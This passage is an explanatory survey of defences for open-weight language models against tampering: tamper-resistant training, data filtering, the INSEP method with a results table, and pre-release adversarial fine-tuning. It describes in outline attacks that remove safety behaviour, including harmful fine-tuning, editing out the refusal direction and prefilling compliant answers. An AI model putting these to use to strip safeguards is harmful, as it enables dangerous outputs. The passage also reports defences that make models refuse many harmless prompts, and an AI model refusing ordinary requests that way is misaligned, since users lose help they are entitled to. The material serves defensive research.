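False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, the tuned model answers 15 of those 100, and the filter blocks 12 of the 15 answers. If the filter also blocks 1% of harmless answers, it blocks about 1,000 of them, more than 80 for every harmful one it blocks.

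### Training open-weight models to resist tampering

Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these checks is compulsory. One response is to train the model so that later fine-tuning has less effect on its safety. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) do this by rehearsing the attack. During training, they repeatedly fine-tune a temporary copy of the model towards harmful behaviour, measure how unsafe the copy has become, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In outline, the objective is to minimise

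average over simulated attacks A of L_safe( A(θ) ) + λ · L_useful( θ )

where A(θ) stands for the model's parameters after an attack. Ordinary safety training would have L_safe(θ) in its place, which measures safety only before anyone tampers with the model. The second term keeps the published model useful.

In the earlier worked example, the safe model's refusal led the harmful answer by 17 units of log-probability, and the attack's shift of 30 units left it 13 behind. If tamper-resistant training reduced the effect of the same attack to 10 units, the refusal would still lead by 7. But an attacker who could continue at that rate for three times as long would again leave the refusal 13 behind. Tamper-resistant training makes an attack require more training, so its value depends on how much more the attacker is willing to do.

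It also depends on how closely real attacks resemble the rehearsed ones. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) independently tested this method and another called RepNoise. They found that small changes in how they ran the attack, some as minor as a different random seed, could make a defence that had looked durable fail. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Success against one fixed attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is durable.

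### Removing dangerous material before pretraining

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. This protection might last longer than refusal training because reversed DPO, in the ideal case, only recovers abilities the model already has. If the model has never learned a technical procedure, an attacker needs suitable data and much more training to teach it.

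In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. The models resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a model connected to a search tool might recover much of what the filter had removed.

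Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It can do little about harassment or hateful writing, which require little such knowledge. The developer also has to decide what to remove before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, and a filter that is too broad could also remove legitimate material on biology and medicine.

### Defending refusal against direct edits

Besides fine-tuning, another threat to an open-weight model is that someone can edit its weights to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. INSEP, the method that Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, makes that direction harder to find.

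At each layer of the network, they project the activations for harmful and harmless prompts onto the direction between the two group averages. The separation is

d = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

If harmful prompts average 6, harmless ones average 0 and both variances are 1, d is 36/2 = 18. If training brings the harmful average down to 1, d falls to 0.5 and the groups largely overlap. Halving every activation would leave d unchanged, so training cannot reduce d just by scaling all the activations down.

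Each training step picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to tell apart and changes a small adapter to bring them closer together. Recalculating the direction that separates them at every step prevents the same signal from moving elsewhere. Other terms in the loss train the model to reproduce its earlier refusals of harmful requests and its own answers to harmless ones. They also train it to refuse even after the opening of a compliant answer.

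Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences. ReFAT and ART train a model to keep refusing after it loses its refusal direction, while AMRA disguises that direction. RR redirects the internal representations of harmful content, LAT trains the model while disturbing its activations, and Booster aims to resist harmful fine-tuning. The comparison used five attacks, four that edited the weights and one that supplied the start of a compliant answer. A classifier scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1.

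The combined score multiplies the absence of harm by the lowest of three answer-quality scores (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless prompts) and by the share of general knowledge the model kept. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Defence | Average harm | Harm under worst attack | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Direct answers (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
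| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 5.1 | 98.7 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 6.4 | 99.5 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 5.8 | 96.6 | 0.61 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.77 | 5.1 | 98.4 | 0.55 |
| LAT | 0.35 | 0.86 | 8.1 | 83.3 | 0.52 |
| RR | 0.52 | 0.91 | 5.0 | 98.7 | 0.46 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 33.0 | 52.7 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 3.9 | 98.8 | 0.29 |

AMRA had the lowest harm, but only because it damaged the model. Barely half of the model's answers addressed the question, and it refused a third of the harmless prompts. LAT also damaged Llama 3.2 1B, lowering harm to 0.003 but raising needless refusals to 86%. A test that counted only harmful answers would have ranked both models first.

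Across all eight models, INSEP averaged 0.80 on the combined score. The next best, RR, averaged 0.56, and undefended models averaged 0.47. INSEP was weakest on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.63 and ART scored 0.61.

This is an independent test of durability for the six older defences, and they did badly. Each scored below the undefended version of at least one of the eight models, and ReFAT did so on five. This is partly unsurprising, since three of the six had a different purpose. Brugere and colleagues also initially ran all the methods at their default settings. A later search over settings improved most of them, but on Qwen2.5 7B the best rival still scored lower than INSEP did under its worst attack.

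No outside group has tested INSEP in a comparable way. In Brugere and colleagues' own tests, most of the attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although they report that it also resisted attacks when the prompts came from a separate collection. They did not test it against harmful fine-tuning or against attackers who adapt their search to the defended model, and they say the method makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

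### Attacking a model before releasing it

Since no known defence makes refusal permanent, a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to consider what the model could do if it stopped refusing. Ordinary safety tests cannot measure this, because a model that refuses a request may or may not be able to fulfil it. Some developers therefore remove the model's refusals in a controlled setting and train it to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field. They then compare it with models already available.

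Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, it was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

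OpenAI later relied on the same estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify text under a policy the user supplies. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the company fine-tuned them from gpt-oss without additional biological or cybersecurity data, so it judged that the earlier worst case still applied. That is reasonable for a small change to a model whose weights are already public, but the same reasoning would not hold for a new model with more knowledge of either field.

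Che and colleagues (2025), cited by Brugere and colleagues, argue that attacks on a model's weights give conservative estimates of its worst-case capability, because they reveal more than prompts alone would. A developer's own attacks can still underestimate the worst case if outsiders have better data or more skill. The estimate also becomes outdated as training methods and the tools around the model improve, even though its weights stay the same. Developers therefore need a margin between the measured result and the level of risk they consider unacceptable.
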